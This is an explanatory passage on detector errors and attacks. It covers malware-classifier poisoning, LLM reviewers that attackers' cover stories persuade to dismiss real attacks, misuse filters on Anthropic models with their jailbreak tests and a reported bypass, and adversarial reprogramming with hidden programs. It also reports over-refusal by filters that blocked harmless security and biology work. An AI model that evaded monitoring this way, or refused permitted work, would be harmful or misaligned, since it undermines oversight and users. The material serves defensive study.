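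The reversed tools made the classifier flag between 16% and 98% of the harmless programs, depending on the method. Changing a little-used part of the file header made MalConv flag 97.6% of harmless programs but hid only 56.0% of malicious ones. Other methods were better at hiding malware than at getting harmless programs flagged, so neither direction was consistently easier. Kozák and Jureček attacked two research classifiers, not commercial products, and an attacker would still have to get the altered programs onto machines that the victim scans. Such an attack could also harm a legitimate software company by getting its programs blocked on customers' machines.

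An operator might respond by adding the wrongly flagged files to the training data, labelled as harmless. This can weaken the detector, because it learns to associate signs of malware with harmless software. In Kozák and Jureček's test, altered files replaced 10% of the training data. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detection rate was 83.9% when the replacements were altered harmless files and 86.1% when they were disguised malware.

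Some attacks change a scanner's results without modifying the files. *On The Vulnerability of Anti-Malware Solutions to DNS Attacks* (2021) describes a security scanner that looks up each file in an online database. An attacker who controlled the network connection forged the replies, and the scanner listed every file as malicious, including parts of the Chrome browser. Forged replies could also make another product fail to detect a trojan.

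Teams overloaded with false alarms often turn off the rule that causes them. *APHRODITE* notes that the system can then no longer detect that type of attack. An exception for one program or user does less damage, but such exceptions accumulate and persist, according to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026). Skylight bypassed Cylance's product by exploiting the whitelisting that Cylance used to prevent false alarms on games. An attacker who can provoke the right false alarms may be able to get an operator to create a similar gap.

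In Canale's simulation of a large company's network, adding exceptions for people and devices that had triggered rules during harmless activity reduced false alarms from 4,310 to 62 a day, while the share of attacks detected fell only from 69% to 60%. This trade-off is good on average, but the tuned rules detected 85% of attacks of the types that existed during tuning and only 22% of attacks of the types Canale added later.

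### Two thresholds and a review queue

Operators can use two thresholds instead of one. The system blocks files that score above the upper threshold, allows those that score below the lower one, and leaves the rest for people to review.

In the normal-curve example, an upper threshold of 3.72 flags only 0.01% of harmless files. If the lower threshold stays at 3.09, reviewers receive about 1,100 files a day, roughly 900 of them harmless. If they judge every file correctly, the company still detects 82% of its malware but blocks only 100 harmless files a day instead of 1,000.

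When attackers lower their files' scores by 1, detection falls to 46% as before, because reviewers never see files that score below the lower threshold. Restoring 82% detection requires setting the lower threshold to 2.09, which increases the review queue to about 18,800 files a day. Reviewers handle the extra false alarms, so users are not affected by them.

Keeping the queue manageable is difficult even without an attack. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) tested a target of 400 referrals a month while incoming files fell from 5,600 to 1,700 a month. A fixed threshold refers a fixed share of similar files, so referrals drifted from the target. Resetting the threshold using the previous six months' scores brought the average to 417, but the classifier's average F1 score on the files it kept fell from 34.1 to 31.5 out of 100 because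 the extra referrals included many files it would have classified correctly.

Canale tried language models as reviewers in the simulated network. The models removed about 90% of the false alarms, cutting them from 33 a day to around three. But they also dismissed between 31% and 44% of the attacks that the earlier stages had detected, which removed those attacks from the analysts' queue.

A stricter arrangement, which sent the riskiest alerts directly to analysts and let the model, Gemini 4, dismiss others only when it reported high confidence, did better. In three simulated runs, it reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without missing any of the attacks whose detection depended on the model. But in three new runs, the model missed four attacks.

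An attacker can also write text meant to persuade the reviewer. Canale let a simulated attacker invent cover stories, such as that a debugging program was authorized for an urgent repair, and try again after each failure. Within eight attempts, a smaller model, Gemini flash-lite, dismissed 56% of the attacks it had previously kept. Restricting the model to confident decisions on lower-risk alerts reduced this to 30%.

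Review capacity also has to grow with the company. When Canale multiplied the simulated company's staff and traffic by ten, one of the better detection systems found 32% of attacks within a limit of ten false alarms a day, down from 62%. The computation per event hardly changed, but for each attack there was ten times as much harmless activity that could take up the analysts' attention.

### More than one detector

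An operator with two detectors can raise an alarm when either flags an input, or only when both do. Ulvila and Gaffney calculated the results for two intrusion detectors whose errors they assumed were independent.

| Rule | False alarms per 100,000 harmless sessions | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Better detector alone | 15 | 72% |
| Weaker detector alone | 100 | 52% |
| Alarm if either flags the session | 115 | 87% |
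| Alarm only if both flag it | 0.015 | 37% |

The "either" rule produces nearly as many false alarms as the two detectors combined. The "both" rule multiplies their false-positive rates together, and their detection rates too, so both rates fall. Which rule has the lower expected cost depends on the base rate and the relative costs of missed attacks and false alarms. On a test network with about 65 attacks per million sessions, the "either" rule was best when a missed attack was 500 times as costly as a false alarm. With settings chosen for those conditions, the pair's expected cost was a little over half that of the better detector alone.

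A second independent detector helps because it supplies new information, whereas moving the threshold of a single detector does not. But if a file is flagged whenever any detector flags it, each added detector also adds false positives. Ten independent detectors with false-positive rates of 0.1% each would together flag about 1% of harmless files. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) therefore treats the combined false-positive rate as the penalty for running an additional tool.

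Detectors with independent errors are hard to build, because a file disguised to evade one often evades another, and attackers can design a file to evade several at once. If two detectors miss exactly the same malware, raising an alarm when either one flags a file catches no more malware than using one alone.

*SLIFER* (2024) tested a chain of malware detectors with jointly tuned thresholds. Tuning raised MalConv's threshold from 0.5 to 0.76, leaving it to catch the clearest cases, and lowered the next detector's from 0.82 to 0.44, but the overall improvement was negligible. The researchers also found that the false-positive rate stayed usable only if they treated files that caused an analysis error as harmless. An attacker who can make the analysis fail may therefore get a file through.

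Detectors that examine different kinds of evidence should make fewer of the same mistakes. In one of Canale's simulations, a system that watched for unusual behaviour caught 70% of attacks that used new malicious programs. This fell to 5% when employees also installed 300 new harmless programs a day, because an unfamiliar program was no longer a useful warning sign. When a static classifier could also trigger alarms on its own, detection rose to at least 95%, with only two to five extra false alarms a day.

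The result depended on the classifier's threshold remaining accurate. When the new harmless programs came from a toolchain missing from the classifier's training data, the combined system raised between 99 and 582 false alarms a day. Combining the classifier's score with other evidence before raising an alarm limited these false alarms, but the detection rate fell to between 49% and 61%.

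## Misuse filters on public language models

Companies that offer language models to the public also use classifiers, called misuse filters, to stop people from getting help with weapons, cyberattacks and other serious harm. These filters block harmful requests to a model or harmful answers from it. They back up the model's training, which teaches it to refuse such requests.

The filter first scores the request, and the system blocks the request if the score exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the model starts to answer. Chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it, so the filter must score the answer before it is complete. It updates the score after every token and cuts the answer off once the score exceeds the threshold.

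### The same question from a defender and an attacker

Analysts can usually tell whether a file is malware by taking it apart or running it on an isolated machine. But many requests to a language model cannot be identified as misuse or legitimate use from their text alone. Someone who asks a model to find security flaws in a program may want to repair them or exploit them, and may use the same words in either case.

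Biology presents the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the examples of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

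A developer has to choose which subjects to block, whoever is asking, and this choice affects what counts as an error. In the system card, or safety report, for its September 2026 model Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that it did not intend the filter to block. Under this definition, if the policy forbids writing attack programs, refusing to write one for an authorized security tester is not a false positive, even though the tester meant no harm. Error rates calculated this way understate how much legitimate work a filter blocks.

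### Training a filter from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the method that Anthropic's later filters build on. The method starts with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules that names forbidden and permitted subjects. For example, the rules on chemical weapons forbid acquiring restricted chemicals but permit explaining high-school chemistry. Without the list of permitted subjects, the filter would block far more harmless questions.

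A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse then writes requests on all these subjects, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers multiply the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques, and they have a model invent new attacks. They train language models to act as filters using these examples and harmless material from contractors. To cover a new danger, they can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

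The filter on answers needs a special training formula, because each label applies to a complete answer but the filter has to judge unfinished ones. Training minimizes

λ · L_text + Σ L_harm(y, pₜ)

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and pₜ is the filter's estimate after the first t tokens. L_harm measures how wrong that estimate is, and the sum runs over every position in the answer. L_text measures how well the filter still predicts the next token, and λ sets the weight of this term. During training, the researchers gradually replace pₜ with the highest estimate so far. This matches how the deployed filter works, where one high estimate ends the answer.

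### What the first filters blocked and what they cost

Sharma and colleagues first tested a very strict version. They offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a method of getting answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total, but none submitted a method that produced all ten answers in even half the detail of an unfiltered model. However, this version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot, which made it unusable as a product.

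For the next version, the researchers expanded the permitted list, reset the thresholds and built the filters from a smaller model. They tested this version only on chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of a set of computer-generated attacks that used disguises not found in the training data, while the model without filters blocked 14%. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from free and paying users of Claude.ai, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

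The drop from 44% to 0.38 points makes the improvement look larger than it was, because the second version covered fewer subjects. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the original subjects, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. People spent thousands of hours attacking the strict first version, whereas the usable second version was tested with attacks prepared in advance, which could not be adjusted to its responses.

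The average over all conversations also obscures differences between users. Refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions, so a chemistry student would run into the filter more often than most users.

### A cheaper filter that reads the model's calculations

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate filters on requests and answers with one that reads the two together. An answer that looks harmless alone may be easier to recognize as harmful when read with the request. This filter took about 50% more compute to run, so they looked for other ways to reduce compute.

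Their solution was to run a check that needs little computation on everything, and a more careful check on only some of it. The first check is a linear probe, which works like the simple mail filter but uses numbers that the language model already computes while writing. For one open model with 27 billion weights, a probe would need about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion. During training, the researchers average the probe's result over 16 tokens so that one odd word does not get a whole answer flagged.

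If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Each z is a total before conversion to a score between 0 and 1. The combination works better than either part because their mistakes are more independent than those of two separate classifiers.

The table compares the designs. The refusal rates are shares of queries in Anthropic's production traffic.

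| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter for both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues measured the last refusal rate, 500 per million queries, in December 2025 on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a trial run alongside the working system. Some of these refusals were presumably justified. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic on to the classifier.

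Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 paper's 0.38%, a more than sevenfold difference, but the earlier figure came from conversations rather than single queries and from a different set of rules. The new design refused only about a third fewer queries than the older design in the table, and the two intermediate designs refused fewer still. The large gain was in computation. If the older filters added about a quarter to the computation needed to run a model, the new ones would add around 1%.

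Paid testers attacked the filtered model for about 1,700 hours, and none found a method that got it to answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unfiltered model gives.

### Fable 5 and its safety margin

Those filters covered a narrow range of questions about weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it added much broader ones for cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). A request that triggers one of these filters goes to a weaker model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at release, and the user receives a notice.

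According to the company's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure cannot be compared with the 0.05% of queries, because a session may contain dozens of queries and the new filters cover far more subjects.

According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful ones and means to block the last two groups. It also deliberately blocks some requests that are probably benign, which it calls a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the filter then reaches only this margin and learns nothing dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

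Security researchers soon complained. Сизов (2026), in *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team, who said that Fable rejected tasks as harmless as reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, a veteran of the field, said that just asking for secure code could get a user moved to the weaker model. A wide safety margin would be expected to produce such complaints, though they do not establish an error rate.

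On June 12 the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to the model after learning of a way to bypass its filters. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1 and retrained the cybersecurity filter during the suspension. Anthropic says the new version blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

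Fable 5 also had a hidden filter that limited help with developing advanced language models. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). In an apology that Willison (2026) quotes, the company explained that a visible filter has to be robust because people can probe it, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. After criticism, Anthropic made the filter visible and told Fortune that further changes might cause more false positives. Facebook's spam defences benefit from similar secrecy, but honest users affected by a hidden filter cannot tell why the model's answers are poor, or appeal.

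Anthropic has since narrowed some of the visible filters. In August it rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the filter, which cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Most of the reduction was in everyday questions about health and education. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Anthropic says the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use research but gives no detection rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the reduction came from a more accurate filter and how much from a looser threshold.

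According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of the company's programming tool Claude Code will see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filter. Part of this reduction comes from a change of policy. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in software and Fable 5 was not, so some requests that the old filter correctly blocked under its rules now go through. Writing programs that exploit the flaws and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) are both still prohibited.

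### Access for vetted users

A filter cannot identify a sender from the request alone, but a company can check that separately. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its Mythos model only to selected companies, through Project Glasswing. The aim, according to Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?*, was to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Mythos 5, which followed in June, is the same model as Fable 5 with the cybersecurity filters lifted.

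Anthropic now runs a Cyber Verification Program for defensive security work and a Life Sciences Verification Program that gives biologists looser filters only for their own field. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can also apply for advanced capabilities on some of the company's less powerful models.

Comparing the paired models gives a rough idea of how much the filters reduce performance in ordinary work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. When a filter interrupted Fable on a security matter, Opus 4.8 finished the task. Chance may explain some of the difference, but Anthropic says the interventions probably lowered Fable's results.

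Vetting leaves many defenders out, at least for a time. When Mythos 5.1 appeared, only some US organizations could use it, and its developer was still negotiating wider access with the government. An attacker who stole a vetted user's account would also get the looser filters.

### Whether strict filters hurt defenders more

Supporters of strict filters cite the models' capabilities. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and it outperformed specialized models without being trained for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Because the potential harm is so great, a filter set to minimize total expected harm would block a very large number of harmless requests to stop one harmful one.

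There is also evidence of actual misuse. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic CEO wants AI companies to slow model development* (2026) summarizes a report in which Anthropic described operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One, linked to China, hit about 50 organizations. These are the company's own accounts of selected cases. They show that attackers want to use Claude, but they don't establish that a wider safety margin would have stopped them.

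The filters stop straightforward attempts. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 complied with none of an outside partner's single harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, writing attack programs and avoiding detection, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

Critics reply that the skills cannot be separated. In *AI #173* (June 2026), the commentator thezvi argued that a model good at writing secure code must be able to recognize insecure code, so a developer must either allow requests to find flaws or give up much of the model's ability to program. Anthropic conceded part of this when it later let Fable 5.1 look for flaws, but it still treats turning a flaw into a working attack as something it can block separately.

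About 100 security leaders made a related argument in an open letter against the June suspension. They said it disarmed defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its GLM-5.2 model (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). The letter was about losing the whole model, which is much worse for a defender than having a weaker model answer some requests, but its reasoning also applies to filters. An attacker who meets a refusal can try another model, while a company's security team may be allowed to use only the approved one. Some malware also contains forbidden text, planted to trigger such refusals and stop a defender's AI scanner.

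How much a filter achieves depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. If an unfiltered model is nearly as good, a refusal delays the attacker by a few minutes and the defender by perhaps an afternoon. If the filtered model is well ahead, the refusal withholds something the attacker cannot replace, and vetted defenders can use the model to repair their systems before attackers get an equivalent. Anthropic applies this reasoning to jailbreaks in its proposed severity scale, which starts with how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools. Strict filters are easiest to justify on the newest models and become harder to justify as other models catch up.

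### The pause on new releases

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company was holding back new models from general release until its misuse filters improve. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause on all new advanced models, while Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says the pause affects only some. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributes the decision to safeguards too weak to prevent potential misuse. The essay also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, but mainly to improve security and alignment.

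For the public, withholding a model has the same effect as filtering out every request. Anthropic's decision to withhold its new models implies that it could not find a filter threshold that allowed enough legitimate work while stopping enough misuse.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders cannot verify the training delay, that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied, and that the products it needed to sell had already shipped on schedule. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on November 9, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. But it also quotes Amodei's estimate that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by keeping Mythos from the public between February and June.

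## Image classifiers reprogrammed to count squares and read digits

In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018), Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein of Google Brain got classifiers of ordinary photographs to count squares and recognize handwritten digits without changing the classifiers' weights. An image classifier can only choose among the labels its developers gave it, but this result shows that fixed labels restrict its uses less than they seem to. Its developers may therefore need to decide which uses to block, as developers of public language models do.

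### Two tasks and a translation between them

The classifier's original task is a function f that maps a photograph x to f(x), one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The attacker wants answers to a new task, g(x̃), where x̃ is a different kind of input. In the simplest experiment, x̃ is a small picture of squares and g(x̃) is the number of squares.

The attacker cannot change f, but controls what goes into the classifier and decides how to interpret what comes out. An input transformation, h_f, turns x̃ into a picture that the classifier accepts. A label mapping, h_g, turns the classifier's label into an answer to the new task. The attacker wants

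h_g(f(h_f(x̃))) = g(x̃)

The attacker transforms the small picture, runs the classifier on the result and translates the label into an answer to the new task. No attack produces the correct answer for every input, so *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) states the aim as approximating the new task well. The attack's accuracy is the share of new inputs for which the translated label is correct.

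Elsayed and colleagues named this kind of attack adversarial reprogramming. In their experiments, the attacker adds one learned pattern, the adversarial program, to every input of the new task. The attacker needs labelled examples to train the pattern, but can then use it on unlabelled inputs.

### From three squares to "white shark"

Each counting picture was 36 by 36 pixels and contained between one and ten white squares with black outlines. Each square measured 9 by 9 pixels and could appear in any of 16 positions on a grid. The classifiers took pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, so the researchers put the small picture in the centre and filled the rest with the adversarial program, which formed a wide, coloured frame. The squares occupied less than 1.5% of the image.

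The researchers mapped the first ten classes on ImageNet's list, in order, to the numbers one to ten. "Tench" meant one square, "goldfish" two, and so on up to "ostrich" for ten. The labels have no connection with the numbers, and any other ten classes could have been used.

Suppose the attacker wants to count the squares in a picture that contains three. The attacker pastes the picture into the frame and gives the combined image to the classifier, which computes a probability for each of its 1,000 classes. "White shark" gets the highest probability, which the attacker reads as three. With a picture of four squares in the same frame, the classifier outputs "tiger shark".

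The formula for the frame is

P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

W is a list of adjustable numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel in the large image. M is a mask that is 0 for every pixel in the central area and 1 everywhere else, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The function tanh compresses any number into the range between −1 and 1, the range of pixel values these classifiers were trained on, so 0.5 becomes about 0.46 and 3 becomes about 0.995. The mask makes the central entries 0, and tanh of 0 is 0, so the program adds nothing in the centre.

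The image that the classifier receives is then

X_adv = X̃ + P

where X̃ is the small picture placed at the centre of an otherwise empty large one. Elsayed and colleagues used the mask only to make the frame easier to see in illustrations, and a program may also cover the data.

### Training the frame

The attacker looks for the W that minimizes, on average over the training pictures,

−log P(h_g(y) | X_adv) + λ‖W‖²

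Here P( · | X_adv) is the probability that the classifier gives to a label; this P is not the frame. The mapping h_g now runs in the opposite direction, from the correct count y to the class that represents it. For a picture of three squares, the first term falls as the probability of "white shark" rises. The second term is the sum of the squared values in W, multiplied by a small constant, λ. It discourages extreme values, which might suit the training pictures but not new ones.

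The attacker lowers this loss in small gradient steps, as in a targeted evasion attack, but must find a single frame that works for every picture of squares, whereas an evasion attack can tailor its perturbation to one photograph.

Training the frame takes much more computation than one evasion attack. For Inception V3, one of the six networks, the researchers took 100,000 steps with 200 pictures each, or 20 million passes through the network. They also had white-box access. Once the frame is trained, the attacker only has to paste in each new picture and look up the label, and the classifier does nearly all the computation.

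### Results on six networks

Elsayed and colleagues attacked six networks that other developers had trained on ImageNet. These networks classified between 76% and 80% of ordinary photographs correctly. The researchers trained a separate program for each combination of network and task. The tasks were counting squares, classifying the handwritten digits of MNIST, and classifying the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Each task has ten possible answers, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

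| Network | Squares counted correctly | Digits, test images | CIFAR-10, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93% | 97.53% | 69.11% |
| Inception V4 | 99.99% | 96.46% | 66.83% |
| Inception ResNet V2 | 99.94% | 97.44% | 67.19% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63% | 95.34% | 62.10% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43% | 96.64% | 63.01% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66% | 94.96% | 58.58% |

The counting results are the most striking, but they are weak evidence that a program works on pictures it wasn't trained on. One to ten squares can be arranged in 16 positions in only 58,650 ways. Training used millions of pictures, so nearly all of the 100,000 test pictures must have been copies of training pictures.

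The digit results do not have this weakness, because the researchers tested the programs on images they had kept out of training. The programs' accuracy on these images differed from their training accuracy by less than 0.6 percentage points, so they had not simply memorized examples.

Reprogramming worked less well on CIFAR-10. Elsayed and colleagues compare the result to that of a typical fully connected network, a simple design that does not use the arrangement of pixels in an image. Mądry and colleagues' classifier, trained for CIFAR-10 in the usual way, was right 95.2% of the time. Elsayed and colleagues could not tell whether no frame could do better or whether their training method failed to find the best one.

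CIFAR-10 is also the least surprising of the three tasks, because both it and ImageNet contain photographs of everyday objects. A July 2018 blog post, *Exploring Adversarial Reprogramming*, makes this point and describes an independent replication on ResNet-18, a smaller network. The blogger's programs classified 96.81% of digits correctly, and 97.87% when the digit was enlarged to fill the image instead of sitting inside a frame. On CIFAR-10, a program with ten arbitrary labels reached 61.84%. Accuracy rose to 67.63% when the blogger assigned each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to the CIFAR-10 class that most often produced it, so that "airliner" could count as "airplane".

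Later researchers gained much more by improving the label mapping. In *You Only Reprogram Once*, Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026) cite an accuracy of 63.0% on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18 with arbitrary labels and a trained frame. Their method reached 86.2% with the same network and 95.3% with a much larger one. The method uses all 1,000 classifier outputs. It calculates their averages for each new class, and how much they vary, from labelled examples, then uses these figures to compute a weighted sum for each possible answer. It also used larger inset pictures, which may account for part of the gain.

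Li and colleagues got these results without training a pattern. On most of their 12 tasks, training one for 20 rounds added little or nothing to accuracy. The clearest exception for ResNet-18 was reading house numbers from photographs, where training raised accuracy from 72.3% to 77.0%. On tasks like CIFAR-10, the classifier's outputs evidently already contain most of the information an attacker needs. However, the attacker must see every output, whereas the 2018 label mapping needs only the classifier's top label once the frame is ready.

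### Scrambled digits and a hardened network

One possible explanation for the 2018 results is that digits and photographs both contain lines, corners and curves, which a network trained on photographs has learned to detect. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues scrambled the pixels of the digits so that nothing looked like a line or a curve, then trained new programs.

The six networks classified between 96.8% and 97.2% of the scrambled digits correctly, and four of them did better on these than on normal digits. The conference version of the paper (Elsayed and colleagues, 2019) added the same test for CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell to between 55% and 56% for all six networks, a loss of up to 13 percentage points.

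The resemblance between the two kinds of image therefore helps with photographs but isn't needed for digits. In 2018 the researchers wrote that knowledge carried over from the original images does not explain the networks' vulnerability, and in 2019 they accordingly revised this to say that it does not completely explain it. Training on ImageNet still seemed to matter, since most networks with random weights were much harder to reprogram.

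Elsayed and colleagues also reprogrammed an adversarially trained version of Inception V3, which then classified 97.52% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.53% for the ordinary version. They suggest several reasons why the defence did not help. Adversarial training prepares a network for small perturbations, but an adversarial program can be as large as the attacker likes. The training also teaches the network to avoid particular mistakes on photographs, which may not affect how it processes digits.

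The researchers tested only one hardened network on one easy task. They also trained its program for longer, with about 30 million passes through the network instead of 24 million, so the hardened network may have been slightly harder to reprogram even though the accuracies were nearly equal.

### Why the program needs a nonlinear network

Goodfellow and colleagues had explained evasion by the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. Reprogramming cannot work this way. Suppose a linear classifier receives the attacker's data x̃ and a program p side by side. Its weights then divide into two lists, v₁ for the data and v₂ for the program, and its output is

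v₁ · x̃ + v₂ · p

The program appears only in the second term, which does not depend on the data. It can push the classifier towards one class by adding the same shift to the outputs for every input, but it cannot change how the classifier processes the data.

For example, suppose a classifier takes two data pixels, a and b, and a program, p, and outputs 2a − b + 3p. Without a program, the output is 2 if only the first pixel is white (a = 1, b = 0) and −1 if only the second is white. A program of p = 1 changes these outputs to 5 and 2, and p = −1 changes them to −1 and −4. The first picture always scores three more than the second. The attacker can swap the names of the classes, but the classifier still combines the pixels in the same way.

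Neural networks also contain nonlinear steps. A common one replaces negative numbers with zero, written max(0, z). Take a tiny network with the output

max(0, a + p₁) − max(0, a + p₂)

where a is a pixel between 0 and 1. If p₁ = 0 and p₂ = −1, the second part is always zero and the output is a. If p₁ = −1 and p₂ = 0, the output is −a. If both are 0, the two parts cancel and the pixel has no effect. The attacker has made the same network count the pixel in favour of a class, count it against the class or ignore it, by changing only the inputs next to it. A large network has a great many such steps, so a frame has many opportunities to change how the network processes the picture inside it.

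The frame affects the network only through its first layer, where it has the same effect as changing the biases, which are constants the network adds to its calculations. A network of this type normally adds the same biases at every position in the image. According to the 2019 version, a frame can differ from pixel to pixel, so it gives the attacker more values to adjust than the network's own biases would.

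The linear argument applies to the program but not to the label mapping. A linear classifier with 1,000 classes still outputs 1,000 different combinations of the pixels, and an attacker could learn something about the data from them, as Li and colleagues' method does from a real network's outputs.

### How the attack differs from its relatives

Reprogramming lets an attacker use a classifier to get answers they don't already have, such as the number of squares in an image. Targeted evasion can't do this because the attacker has to choose the classifier's answer in advance. The adversarial program can also be large and conspicuous, because the finished image has no original label that people must still be able to recognize.

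Researchers had already found universal perturbations, single patterns that cause errors on many different images. Brown and colleagues' "toaster" sticker is similar. An adversarial program is also one pattern for all inputs, but the classifier's output has to vary with the picture in the middle of the frame, so a frame that always produced "white shark" would have failed.

Developers who want to use an existing network for a new purpose usually choose transfer learning, in which they retrain some of the network's weights or train a new classifier on its internal features. This requires more access than the ability to send inputs, but it normally gives better results than reprogramming. Reprogramming is for people who cannot alter the model or do not have permission to.

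Elsayed and colleagues also compare their attack to parasitic computing, in which one computer uses ordinary communication to get others to solve a problem. In a 2001 experiment, researchers used the checksum, a calculation that servers perform to detect damaged messages. They sent servers around the world messages containing possible solutions to a logic problem, designed to fail the checksum if the solution was wrong. The servers discarded the messages that failed and replied only to those with correct solutions. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Parasite corrals computer power*, the communication took more effort than the servers saved.

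Reprogramming gives the attacker more computation for each message, because a single image sets off billions of calculations in a large network. It is still less powerful than attacks in which a crafted input runs arbitrary code on the target's computer, because the attacker gets only the network's answers and no access to the machine or its files.

### Small, faint and hidden programs

Anyone looking at the counting images would immediately notice the coloured frame, so Elsayed and colleagues tried to make programs less visible in tests with Inception V3 and the digit task.

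The researchers first shrank the frame. The network classified 96% of the digits correctly when the program covered 55% of the image's pixels, 95% when it covered 24%, and 83% when it covered only 5%.

The researchers next kept the program large but limited how much it could change any pixel, which made the program almost invisible. The digit remained visible in the middle of the image.

To hide the digit as well, they used an ordinary ImageNet photograph as a cover. They scrambled the digit's pixels across the image, always in the same order, and put the program in the remaining positions. They then scaled the whole pattern down and added it to the photograph:

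X_adv = clip(X_photo + α · tanh(scrambled digit + masked program))

The small number α sets the strength of the pattern, and "clip" keeps every pixel within the permitted range. The attacker trains the program as before, but with the photograph and the scrambling already in place. The result looks like a normal photograph, but the network's label depends on the hidden digit.

The researchers tried limits of 3%, 6% and 10% on the change to each pixel. Accuracy ranged from 77% to 96% across the faint programs and the fully hidden ones. The researchers suggest that an attacker could do better by choosing the photograph carefully or hiding the data in a more elaborate way.

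These images might get past a person who looks at them one at a time, but an operator who compares logged queries would find thousands of near-copies from one user, because every image uses the same cover photograph. Monitoring for similar queries is already a defence against evasion, and *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) examines whether it also works against reprogramming. According to the paper, nobody had previously proposed a defence against reprogramming by an attacker who can only send queries. An attacker might respond by training one program to work with many different photographs, though Elsayed and colleagues did not try this.

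### The harms the researchers foresaw

Elsayed and colleagues thought attackers might use reprogramming to steal computation. In their example, an online photo service uses a classifier to label its users' pictures. A spammer could reprogram the classifier to solve CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles websites use to block automated sign-ups, and use the answers to open fake accounts.

The researchers did not steal any computation in the 2018 experiments. They had the weights of all six networks and ran them on their own computers, as any attacker with the same access could. The new tasks were also too easy to be worth stealing computation for, since a small network on a phone can read handwritten digits. Solving CAPTCHAs would be more valuable, but nobody had shown that a frame could make a photo classifier do it.

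The attacker also needs a program that works on the service's own model. In the blogger's replication, a program trained on ResNet-18 failed on AlexNet, which labelled almost every image "jigsaw puzzle" whatever digit it contained. The program also failed on ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, two larger networks of the same family. It failed even on ResNet-18 when the blogger photographed one of the images with a phone and gave the network the photograph, which it also labelled "jigsaw puzzle".

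The blogger's tests were informal and did not include training a program on several networks at once, a technique that had made evasion attacks transfer better. But they suggest that an attacker would need a copy of the service's exact model, which the attacker could have if the company uses a freely available one without changing it. Without a copy, the attacker could train the program by querying the service itself, a black-box method that other researchers developed later.

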